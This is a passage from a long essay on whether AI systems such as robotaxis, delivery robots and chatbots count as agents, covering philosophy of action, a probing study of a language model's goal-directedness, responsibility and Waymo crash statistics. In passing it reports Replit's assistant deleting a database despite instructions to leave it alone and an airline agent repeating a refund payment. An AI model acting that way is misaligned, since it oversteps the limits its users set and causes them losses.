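A different design could change some of these entries. A car that only imitates recorded driving might have habits without representing how good each outcome would be, which would lower its goal-directedness. A chatbot that keeps notes across conversations could plan further ahead.

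Dung ranks one system above another overall only when it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. A language-model agent therefore ranks above the same model without tools. Neither the language-model agent nor a robotaxi ranks above the other, because the car is ahead on goal-directedness and the agent is probably ahead on planning. They can be compared only on particular dimensions.

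Not everyone chooses the same dimensions. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities, including learning from the difference between what a system expected and what happened. They point out that driverless taxis would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action. The passenger gives the destination, and the car works out its own intermediate goals.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, use only three dimensions of agency: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. They propose to measure these inside a language model and adjust them with "agency sliders", but they have not yet shown that this works. Persistence is useful for thinking about failures because more of it isn't always better. For example, the airline's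 agent persists by responding to a timeout with a second payment to the customer, which loses the airline $345 that a less persistent agent would have saved.

### A test of behaviour and of what is inside

A system can fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it has a mistaken picture of the world. Behaviour alone may not show which explanation is right. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by examining a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

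Researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, to find its way through 300 square grids, with ten attempts at each. The grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model received the whole map as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The researchers counted how many of its moves belonged to a shortest route.

On the smallest grids, 97.3 percent of the model's moves were correct, compared with 78.7 percent on the largest. Walls made more difference than grid size. The model made no wrong moves on open floors, but a third of its moves in the mazes were wrong.

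The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes keep the difficulty the same, much as rewording a request keeps its meaning the same. They made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so on this task the model passed the kind of test that the subscription agent failed.

The model could also pursue an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and did not always suppress that association when the key was useless. An observer who assumed that the model wanted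 only to reach the goal would have predicted most of its behaviour, but not its moves towards a useless key.

The researchers trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly. Its maps showed the walls imprecisely, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two steps of their real positions. So the model seems to hold a rough map, or at least information from which a probe can build one.

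The researchers next worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They concluded that many of the model's failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of direction towards the goal.

That figure probably overstates the case. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a wrong move will sometimes match an inaccurate map by chance. The reconstructed maps also explained the model's moves slightly less well overall, with 82.5 percent correct on the reconstructed maps and about 87 percent on the real grids. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also lets more moves count as correct.

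A second probe tested for plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time just before the model began to reason and 66.5 percent of the time after the reasoning, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3 percent of cases, but random guessing would do so in about 0.1 percent. The model's activity therefore contains some information about moves several steps ahead.

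The evidence is weakest on whether the map guides the model's behaviour. If the model uses the map to choose its moves, changing the map should change them. The researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This affected the moves only when they changed every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The probe may have found information that the model holds but does not use in that form.

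The experiment covers one model and one simple task, so it cannot settle whether a customer-service agent has goals. The method would be easier to apply to a conventional self-driving car, because engineers can read its list of objects without a probe.

### Do these tests let in too much?

Critics object that tests like these count so many things as agents that calling something an agent tells us little about it. Dennett accepts that one can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, saying that it "wants" the room at a certain temperature and "believes" the room is too cold. The causal test excludes a thermostat considered alone, but includes one considered together with its designers. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, examines another broad definition, on which an agent is distinct from its surroundings and acts on them according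 to some goal or norm. He finds that every kind of AI system he considers meets this definition, including programs that follow fixed rules, and that even a biological cell can qualify.

One response is to tighten the test. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Saying that it is looking for food reveals what these episodes have in common, which a description of its physiology is unlikely to do. Under this condition, there is no need to attribute desires to a thermostat, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. A robotaxi has a better claim to having desires. It may wait behind a van, change lanes or take another street, and all of these help it reach the same address.

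The more common response is that agency comes in degrees, so counting a thermostat as a minimal agent does no harm. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny a robot vacuum cleaner some claim to agency, as long as we are clear about how limited that agency is. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that people stop arguing over whether AI systems will "be agents" at all. Longin reaches a similar position by objecting to strict definitions. A definition that requires human-like mental states excludes every current machine, so it is no better than a broad one at describing how a vacuum cleaner differs from a humanoid robot.

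The reply works well against the complaint that these tests ignore differences, since a profile like Dung's records more differences than a yes-or-no answer can. It is less convincing when someone needs a cut-off, as in a law that applies to "agents", because a scale does not specify how much agency is enough.

It also assumes that thermostats and people have the same kind of agency in different degrees. Some philosophers deny this. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within the rigid bounds of objectives that people programmed into them. If agency requires goals of one's own, a robotaxi does not come closer to being an agent by driving more skilfully towards its passenger's destination.

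## Agency judged by whether the goals and reasons are the system's own

A robotaxi that waits behind a van and then passes it behaves as if it wanted to get by. Many philosophers would say that only the passenger wants anything and that the car just carries out goals that she and Waymo's engineers have set. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates two questions. The first is whether a piece of behaviour is an action or merely happens to the system, as when a doctor's hammer makes a knee jerk. The second is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly studied healthy adults, who obviously can act, so they have concentrated on the first question. With a machine, the second has to be answered before the first, because if a robotaxi can't act, none of its swerves is an action.

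### Acting for a reason

The most influential account of action comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who wrote in the 1950s and 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the version that grew out of Davidson's work the "standard theory". Applied to machines, it gives this argument:

1. An agent is something that can act intentionally.
2. To act intentionally is to act for a reason, which usually combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it.
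3. The goal and the belief must cause the behaviour, and cause it in the right way.
4. So a machine is an agent only if its own goals and beliefs cause its behaviour in the right way.

An action need not be intentional in every respect. If you intentionally turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting him is still something you did. Likewise, the Coco operator in Chicago who broke a bus shelter did so while intentionally steering round a post, so breaking it was the operator's action. Two days earlier, a Serve robot broke another pane, apparently under the control of its software. That crash was the robot's action only if the robot was doing something intentionally, such as heading for an address. If it wasn't, the crash was just something that happened, like a loose roof tile breaking a window.

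Philosophers have not worked out what "in the right way" requires. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement they would justify, but he does not let go on purpose. Something similar could happen in a car if the planner rated stopping as the best option, but the calculation overloaded the computer and the failure triggered the emergency brake. The car would make the stop the planner selected, but only because of a fault.

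When nothing goes wrong, a conventional planner fits the causal part of the theory fairly well. In the delivery-van example, the destination and the penalties function as a goal, the list of objects and the predictions as beliefs, and the calculation that combines them makes the car wait. Philosophers disagree about whether these numbers really are goals and beliefs. For Dennett, it is enough that treating them that way predicts what the car will do. Most defenders of the standard theory require internal states that represent the world, and an ability to use what those states represent as premises in reasoning. A collision penalty of 30 might be the car's own representation of danger, or it might be a number that only engineers interpret as danger. Davidson, stricter still, thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which would exclude robotaxis, delivery robots and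 cats.

An end-to-end driving network may not contain a separate goal and belief. A person driving home by habit doesn't deliberate over each turn of the wheel either, but defenders of the standard theory say that her habits serve a longer-term intention, such as getting home. In a car that imitates recorded driving, the obvious candidate for such an intention is to reach the destination, which the passenger supplied.

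As Wong explains it, Anscombe counts an action as intentional if the agent can answer the question "Why?" from its own point of view. A robotaxi can't answer, although its engineers may find an answer in its records. But the airline's language-model agent can write that it refunded $345 because the customer cancelled after 28.5 hours.

On the standard theory, that sentence states the agent's reason only if what it describes helped to cause the payment. A developer could test this by editing the written reasoning before the agent pays. If changing "28.5 hours" to "20.5 hours" makes the agent pay $420, the sentence has an effect. If the agent pays $345 either way, the explanation is probably just a plausible story. The effect could still resemble the climber's case, since the model might pick $420 only because that figure appears often in the text. To check, the developer could also change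 the airline's cut-off from 24 hours to 20 and see whether the refund drops back to $345. An agent whose refund changed as expected both times would be using the sentence much as a person uses a belief.

At a symposium reported in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text. She is right that a model's talk of reasons is weak evidence that it has them, since its training text is full of people giving reasons. But on the standard theory, agency depends on whether a system's internal states are organised so that they cause the right behaviour. A statistical system could be organised that way, so being statistical does not rule out agency.

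### Keeping oneself going

A bacterium swims towards sugar without, as far as anyone knows, believing or wanting anything. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to explain such simple cases. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from single cells instead. Their argument, applied to machines, runs as follows:

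1. An agent is a distinct individual that marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary.
2. It is the active source of its dealings with those surroundings.
3. It regulates those dealings by norms of its own, so it can fail by its own standard.
4. Robots get their identity and their norms from designers and observers.
5. So robots are not agents.

Barandiaran and colleagues use examples to show why an agent must meet all the conditions. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor follows no norm. A kitten needs to stay warm, but when its mother warms it, she is the one acting. A bacterium that uses its own energy to swim towards food meets every condition.

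Being the source of an activity is harder to define than it sounds. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it undergo nearly the same physics on the way down. Nor does it help to ask who supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at who changes the conditions of the interaction. In simplified form:

*dS/dt = F(S, E)*

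*dE/dt = G(S, E)*

*Δp = H(S)*

Here *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its surroundings. Each changes in a way that depends on both, whether the system is a diver or a falling rock. Unlike the rock, an agent can at certain times change *p*, which stands for some of the conditions under which the system and its surroundings affect each other. The surroundings typically don't change *p*. The diver changes it by pushing off, after which gravity takes over. A self-driving car does something similar when it turns its front wheels, which changes how the road pushes on it. By this measure, self-driving cars and delivery robots can reasonably be called sources of their own activity.

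They do much worse on norms. A delivery robot that turns back to its charging station when its battery drops to 15 percent looks like a bacterium heading for sugar, but the two differ in what happens if they fail. A bacterium consists of chemical reactions that keep rebuilding one another and the membrane around them. If it runs out of energy for long enough, the reactions stop, the membrane breaks down, and the bacterium no longer exists. If the robot runs out, it stands on the pavement until somebody collects it, and it works as before once charged, because its frame, motors and software don't need power to stay intact. An engineer also chose the 15 percent threshold. On this view, a flat battery may mean a cold dinner for the customer and a delay for the company, but nothing is at stake for the robot, and the same is true of a robotaxi.

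Barandiaran and colleagues allow for people who act against their own survival, as hunger strikers do, because norms can also belong to a psychological or cultural way of life, provided that it sustains itself too. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces such a development from the first self-maintaining cells to human autonomy. A non-living machine might also meet the definition if it had to keep repairing its own parts to go on existing, but no robotaxi, delivery robot or chatbot does that.

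*Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the same conditions to language models like the one behind ChatGPT. They do not produce or sustain themselves, and their norms come from scores that developers apply in training. They are also mostly reactive, because they wait for a prompt. This last judgment is less firm for language-model agents, because each step they write becomes part of the input for the next, so they partly create the situation they respond to. They therefore have a stronger claim than a plain chatbot to be the source of their activity, though not to have norms of their own.

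### Goals that came from someone else

Formosa and colleagues also take a bacterium as their model of basic agency, but they put more weight on where a system's goals come from:

1. An agent responds to its surroundings in pursuit of its own aims.
2. People fix the objectives of current AI systems in advance, through programming and training, and the systems cannot go beyond them.
3. So current AI systems only appear to be agents.

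One argument for the second premise is that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens. This is too strong for language-model agents. An airline's refund agent, for example, can correct its requests within a session after the payment tool changes. But it is learning a better way to pay the right amount, which is a goal the airline gave it.

Human goals also have outside sources. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, warned at the symposium against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing. Nobody chooses to feel hungry, and a child may want to become a doctor because her parents praised doctors. Evolution gave the bacterium its goal of survival, so if an outside origin disqualified a goal, the bacterium would not be an agent. Survival may matter to the bacterium in a way that a refund does not matter to software,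 but that repeats the argument from self-maintenance, which does not depend on where the goal came from.

Formosa and colleagues have a stronger case about autonomous agency, which they find in mature humans and which requires the ability to examine and change one's own values. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described part of this as having desires about one's desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. The reply that people also get their values from their upbringing is weaker here, since most people also learn to question what they were taught. A robotaxi can't decide that it has given too much weight to the risk of obstructing buses, so Waymo's engineers had to make that change. A chatbot can write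 a criticism of its instructions, but this hardly counts as revising its values if it behaves the same way afterwards.

Few animals could meet this standard either, so a machine that fails it may still be an agent of some kind. Formosa and colleagues grant a self-driving car "basic machine autonomy" because, unlike a remote-controlled car, it can find its way without a person directing each movement.

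The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can produce systems that act for goals. Such an argument needs the premises that a system acts for a goal if it behaves as it does because of what that behaviour has achieved, and that reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it has earned a reward. If both are true, a program that learns by trial and error to open doors would be opening them in order to get through, even if no engineer wrote an instruction about doors.

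Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning at Humboldt University, was more cautious at the symposium. She found rudimentary forms of identity, influence and goal-directedness in such systems, but pointed out that designers still specify the goal and draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. The two positions are not far apart, since a system can learn its own intermediate goals, such as opening doors, while someone else decides what earns the reward. How far this supports calling a particular machine an agent depends on its training. Developers train chatbots partly by reward. A car that only imitates recorded driving has not learned from the results of its own actions, and the hand-written parts of a delivery robot's navigation software have not learned anything.

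### Whether anything is up to the system

Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, borrows a test from the philosopher Helen Steward, who calls agents entities that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but it can settle when, by what route and how fast. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, turn this into a threshold that does not require life or consciousness:

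1. What an agent does is up to it, within limits set by its surroundings and by the ways it can interact with them.
2. What it does also depends on its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual.
3. A system whose behaviour does not relate to it as an individual in this way is not an agent.

They conclude that current language models fall short, but that developers might build an agent by combining existing designs.

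A robotaxi makes many decisions from moment to moment, such as when to pull out from behind a van. But two Waymo cars with the same software would presumably make the same decision in the same place, whatever each had met on earlier trips, because the company sends corrections to the whole fleet and the cars all learn the same things. The same applies to delivery robots that share software. A chatbot that keeps notes on its earlier conversations comes closer to having goals and reasons of its own, because two copies with different notes may handle the same request differently.

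Chatbots are also less predictable than most machines, and van Lier considers whether this might support calling them agents. In her account, agents follow stable patterns but can depart from them, and chance partly determines a language model's words. But if a random draw makes the shop's chatbot tell one customer that she has 90 days to return a coat, the chatbot has not chosen that answer. Van Lier leaves open whether language models are agents, and asks whether they can choose not to respond, or settle anything without a prompt.

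She argues mainly against Luciano Floridi, who thinks that language models are already agents. In a passage she quotes, he writes that we have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to "understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". She objects that he uses "agent" too broadly. He and J. W. Sanders gave a definition in 2004 that counts anything that starts a change in its surroundings as an agent, so an earthquake qualifies. Her objection works against that definition, but Formosa and colleagues credit Floridi and Sanders with narrower criteria: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. The objection doesn't work against those, because an earthquake doesn't adapt.

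Van Lier also argues that a language model produces meaningful text only together with a person who prompts and corrects it, so the real agent is the pair. This describes someone drafting a letter with a chatbot well. It fits Replit's assistant less well, because the assistant deleted a database despite instructions to leave it alone.

At the 2026 symposium, Barandiaran suggested that current AI may be "intelligence without agency", almost the reverse of Floridi's description. The two could agree on every fact about how ChatGPT works and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because Floridi judges agency by what a system brings about and Barandiaran by how it keeps itself in existence.

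### Whether a chatbot is one thing over time

All these views assume that there is a definite something whose goals and reasons are in question. For language-model agents, Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt it:

1. To count as an agent, a system must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same thing over time and from one session to the next, and avoid constant contradiction.
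2. A language model keeps no record between runs, picks its words partly at random, can change its answer when the wording changes, and meets the world only as text.
3. Adding memory and tools reduces these problems without removing them.
4. So language-model agents struggle to meet any ordinary definition of an agent.

Suppose a thousand customers are using the airline's agent at once. One could count a single agent, because one model writes every reply, or a thousand, because each conversation has its own record. If the agent promises a customer to waive a fee and the harness later drops that message from the record, the agent may deny making the promise. A person can forget a promise too, but she can still be identified by her body as the one who made it. Perrier and Bennett note that a company has no body either, and that the law gives it a stable identity. An airline could do something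 similar by giving each conversation a number and a permanent record.

A model's lack of memory is a limited objection, because the system being judged includes the model's harness and records. Inconsistency is a harder problem, because even a system with a complete record may answer the same request differently when it is worded differently. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring these properties before, during and after deployment, so even on their approach a particular agent may turn out to be fairly stable. The objection mostly doesn't apply to self-driving cars and delivery robots, because each has a body that anyone can identify again the next day. Chatbots are the best able of the three to give reasons, but it is also hardest to show that the same agent gave them.

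### Who is responsible

Even if a robotaxi were an agent, it might not deserve blame for driving past a school bus. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts, but it is not morally to blame. On the usual view, a system can be blamed only if it can deliberate rationally and know what morality requires, and both abilities require consciousness. Formosa and colleagues think a future system without consciousness might still have a limited form of moral agency, but that people would probably owe it no moral duties because it could not experience harm to its interests.

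People can also be responsible for harm that nobody intended. *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law* (Hornsby, 1998) gives recklessness, negligence and strict liability as legal examples. A reckless person knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, a negligent one fails to take reasonable care, and under strict liability someone must pay even if they were careful. A company can be liable in any of these ways whether or not its machine is an agent, and the tribunal in the Air Canada case decided who should pay without settling that question. Trudy Perez can sue Starship without proving that the delivery robot that knocked her down was an agent.

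Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap". They argue that people are responsible only for what they can control, that nobody has enough control over some of the things machines do, and that machines can't be responsible themselves, so nobody is responsible for those things. Waymo's school-bus fault is a plausible example, since perhaps no single engineer could have foreseen it. But Waymo decided how much to test the software, when to release it and how soon to correct it. Any gap therefore seems to affect personal blame more than the company's duty to pay and to put things right. Van Lier cites two responses. Sven Nyholm treats an automated car as an agent collaborating with people who supervise it and have authority over it, so one can look to those people for responsibility. Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists.

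*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives a reason why a chatbot can't take on responsibility through what it writes. People who make commitments also hold one another to them, but a language model takes no part in this, even though people can assess its output. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the customer can hold only the airline to it.

Whether a system is an agent affects how far people should trust it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that we could give responsibilities to a language model that was an agent like us, because we could expect it to understand why something is wrong. With a system that only resembles an agent, we should keep fail-safes in place. Replit's assistant might write a convincing apology for deleting the database, but a developer would still be wise not to let it delete data.

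Failing to recognize an agent also does harm. Alexis Morin-Martel, a philosopher who spoke at the symposium, described "agentic distrust", in which people suspect that whoever they are talking to is not a genuine agent. A customer who takes a human employee for a chatbot may ignore her or treat her as an object to manage.

Dominic Martin, a professor of ethics, advised the symposium to start from questions such as responsibility and governance rather than the metaphysics of AI consciousness. This is good advice for deciding compensation, because a court can ask who built the machine, who profits from it and who could have prevented the harm. It works less well for blame, because whether a robotaxi deserves it for passing a school bus depends on whether the robotaxi could have understood that passing was wrong. Nothing in Waymo's account of the fault suggests that it could.

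## How machine errors differ from human errors

Researchers can compare a robotaxi's failures with a human driver's without deciding whether the robotaxi is an agent. Psychologists have studied human error for decades, and crash records exist for both robotaxis and human drivers.

### How people go wrong

The psychologist James Reason sorted errors by what the person intended. In a slip, the action doesn't go as planned, as when a doctor means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams of a drug and writes 5. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as a nurse forgetting to give a dose on time. In a mistake, the person does what she planned, but the plan is wrong. Reason divides mistakes further in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. Some come from misusing a rule. A doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic may assume flu and miss meningitis, because flu is usually the right answer. Others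 happen in situations so new that the person has no rule to apply and must improvise.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, adds violations, in which someone deliberately breaks a rule, usually to get a job done and rarely out of malice. Training helps prevent mistakes but does little to prevent slips, because skilled people make slips during tasks they no longer need to think about. Better equipment does more to prevent slips. To reduce violations, the HSE recommends making rules practical and explaining the reasons for them.

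Reason argues that human errors are far from random. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales tried to pass under a low railway bridge and sheared off the top deck, killing six people. He normally drove that route in a single-decker, and told the inquest that it "was not in my mind" that he was driving a double-decker. About 40 percent of absent-minded slips happen this way, when a strong habit takes over. In general, Reason says, people fall back on frequent and familiar responses when attention, memory or knowledge runs short. Some locations also make errors more likely. British studies of trains that passed red signals found that a few signals accounted for a very large share of the cases, which suggests that the main problem was where the signals were placed rather than who was driving.

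Some of Waymo's failures fit these categories quite well. When the software lost an officer's order after he dropped out of view, the result looked like a lapse. The cars that moved out of a school bus's way misapplied a rule that works for city buses. The outcomes resemble those of human errors, but the causes are different; for example, nothing had distracted the car from the officer.

Deliberate violations are harder to find in a machine. A robotaxi that crosses the centre line to pass a van breaks a rule, but only because engineers set the penalty for crossing low enough, so if anyone decided that the rule could be broken, the engineers did.

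### What human drivers do wrong

In *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995) surveyed more than 1,600 drivers about three kinds of behaviour. Lapses mostly inconvenience the driver, errors are misjudgements and failures to notice things, and violations are deliberate departures from safe practice. Drivers who reported more violations had more accidents, but a tendency to lapses or errors did not predict accidents. Because drivers reported on themselves, and people remember speeding better than failing to notice a cyclist, the survey may have missed a link between errors and accidents. According to *Network models of driver behavior*, the original 1990 study only hypothesised that errors and violations have different psychological causes, though later researchers often cited it as proof.

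Many deaths on American roads involve violations. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), 39,254 people died that year. Of those deaths, 30 percent were in crashes involving a drunk driver, 29 percent in crashes involving speeding, 8.2 percent distraction and 1.6 percent drowsiness. The shares overlap, since about 3,000 of the car and light-truck drivers in fatal crashes were both drunk and speeding. The drowsiness figure is probably too low, because police have no test for tiredness like the blood test for alcohol.

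A robotaxi can't drink, doze off or look at a phone, and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. The cars' advantage over human drivers should therefore be largest in crashes caused by alcohol, fatigue, distraction or speeding.

### Where Waymo's advantage is largest

To the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Over their 271.3 million driverless miles, the difference is

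*(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 = 841 crashes*

This matches the number of crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. Each of those crashes would have injured at least one person, so the number of people spared would be at least as high. Waymo also divides its injury crashes by type, and compares them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
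|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road into a tree, have almost disappeared with robotaxis. This is expected, because human drivers can cause such crashes by drinking, speeding or falling asleep. Crashes at intersections have also dropped, probably for more than one reason. Drivers there have to obey signals and watch several directions at once, and a robotaxi's sensors cover every direction all the time.

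Front-to-rear crashes fell by only about half. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo's cars still have fewer such crashes per mile than people do, although a list of Waymo's crashes alone might suggest that its cars have a special weakness here. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, explains that a type that falls by a smaller percentage than crashes overall makes up a larger share of those that remain.

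### Who hits whom

Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault, and it counts vehicles rather than collisions. If one human driver rear-ends another, the benchmark counts both cars. About half of the 169 expected front-to-rear cases, roughly 85, would therefore be cars hit from behind.

If Waymo's cars never ran into the car ahead, but other drivers hit them from behind as often as they hit anyone else, Waymo's cars would have had about 85 front-to-rear injury crashes, and they actually had 88. The close match may be partly luck, especially since some of these crashes involve more than two vehicles, but the most likely explanation is that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle in front and can do little about the driver behind.

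Older data from several companies show a similar imbalance. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) counted 252 crashes in which a human-driven car rear-ended an automated one and 67 in which the automated car rear-ended the human-driven one. The software, rather than a test driver, was driving the automated car in about 161 (64 percent) of the first group and about 19 (28 percent) of the second.

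The car in front can share the blame for a rear-end crash. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag, the driver behind may have no time to react, and Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that overcautious turning can also lead to rear-end crashes. But if Waymo's cars often drove this way, other drivers should hit them more often than they hit one another, and the figure of 88 is little evidence of that.

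Insurance claims are closer to a measure of fault, because people usually claim against the driver they hold responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population.

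### Whether the comparison is fair

One objection is that Waymo produces the comparison itself. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and that its methods have passed peer review. The human rate also includes an estimate, because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police and Waymo raises the benchmark to account for them. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be roughly 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about a quarter of it.

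The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made a separate comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with the crash reports that automated-vehicle companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and events that weren't real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes with the automation engaged. They judged which of these an ordinary person would have reported to the police, counting any crash that set off an airbag but excluding a car that scraped its underside entering a car park.

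Of the crashes, 22 percent qualified. Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82 percent.

A reduction of 68 percent implies that human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes. Because Waymo's count was only 64, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from roughly 59 to 75 percent. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to include could matter more. If they had been far too lenient with Waymo and the right count was 128, the reduction would be 36 percent, and the robotaxis would still have had fewer crashes than human drivers.

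The IIHS results are less uniform than Waymo's. The crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though on a small sample. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and dense areas tend to have more crashes. This gives San Francisco a human crash rate of 6.71, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. The weighting is sensible, but it may explain part of the gap.

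The IIHS study also isn't fully independent, because it relies on Waymo for the mileage. Companies must report their crashes but not how far they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage. However, Waymo's true injury-crash rate would be as high as the human benchmark only if the company were overstating its miles more than fivefold.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers, and a careful driver might object to that. Waymo says that it is measuring its cars' effect on traffic as it is now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is a good answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a weaker one for a passenger who could ride with a sober friend. Removing 30 percent of human injury crashes for drink and another 29 percent for speeding, as if the two never overlapped, would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 1.5, still more than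 twice Waymo's. This is only a rough guide, because those shares come from deaths across the whole country and the calculation leaves in the miles that drunk and speeding drivers covered. Removing those miles would raise the remaining rate.

Newer cars may also explain the difference, since many can brake automatically or warn a driver who drifts out of lane. The Swiss Re study therefore compared Waymo with recent models driven by people. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

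The benchmark also covers only surface streets, so it can't be used to compare the cars with people on freeways. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. None of its current cities has much snow.

The data leave out offences that hurt nobody, whether a robotaxi or a person commits them. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. If a robotaxi cut across a cyclist's path and she swerved into a parked van, the crash would not count. This treats robotaxis and human drivers alike, but it omits the harm that either causes without contact.

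Waymo accepts that its cars haven't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of death rates. At the 2024 national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would produce about three deaths over the distance they have driven.

### An older study that seems to disagree

In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding reported that automated cars did worse than human drivers at dawn or dusk and during turns. They compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance and about 35,000 crashes of ordinary vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated cars as for ordinary ones, and the odds that it happened during a turn were nearly twice as high.

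The study compared crashes with other crashes and didn't take account of miles driven, so it doesn't show that a robotaxi is five times as dangerous as a human driver at dusk. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes, 5 of them at dusk, and automated cars have 20, 4 of them at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 5 to 95 for human drivers and 4 to 16 for automated cars. The odds for automated cars are 4.75 times as high, even though they have fewer crashes at dusk.

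The result for dusk also depends heavily on the matching. Before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5 percent of crashes in the automated group, which included driver assistance, and 4.9 percent in the human group. Changing light may confuse cameras, as Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest, but this is weak evidence for it. Their California crash data also end in June 2023, and companies have replaced much of the software since.

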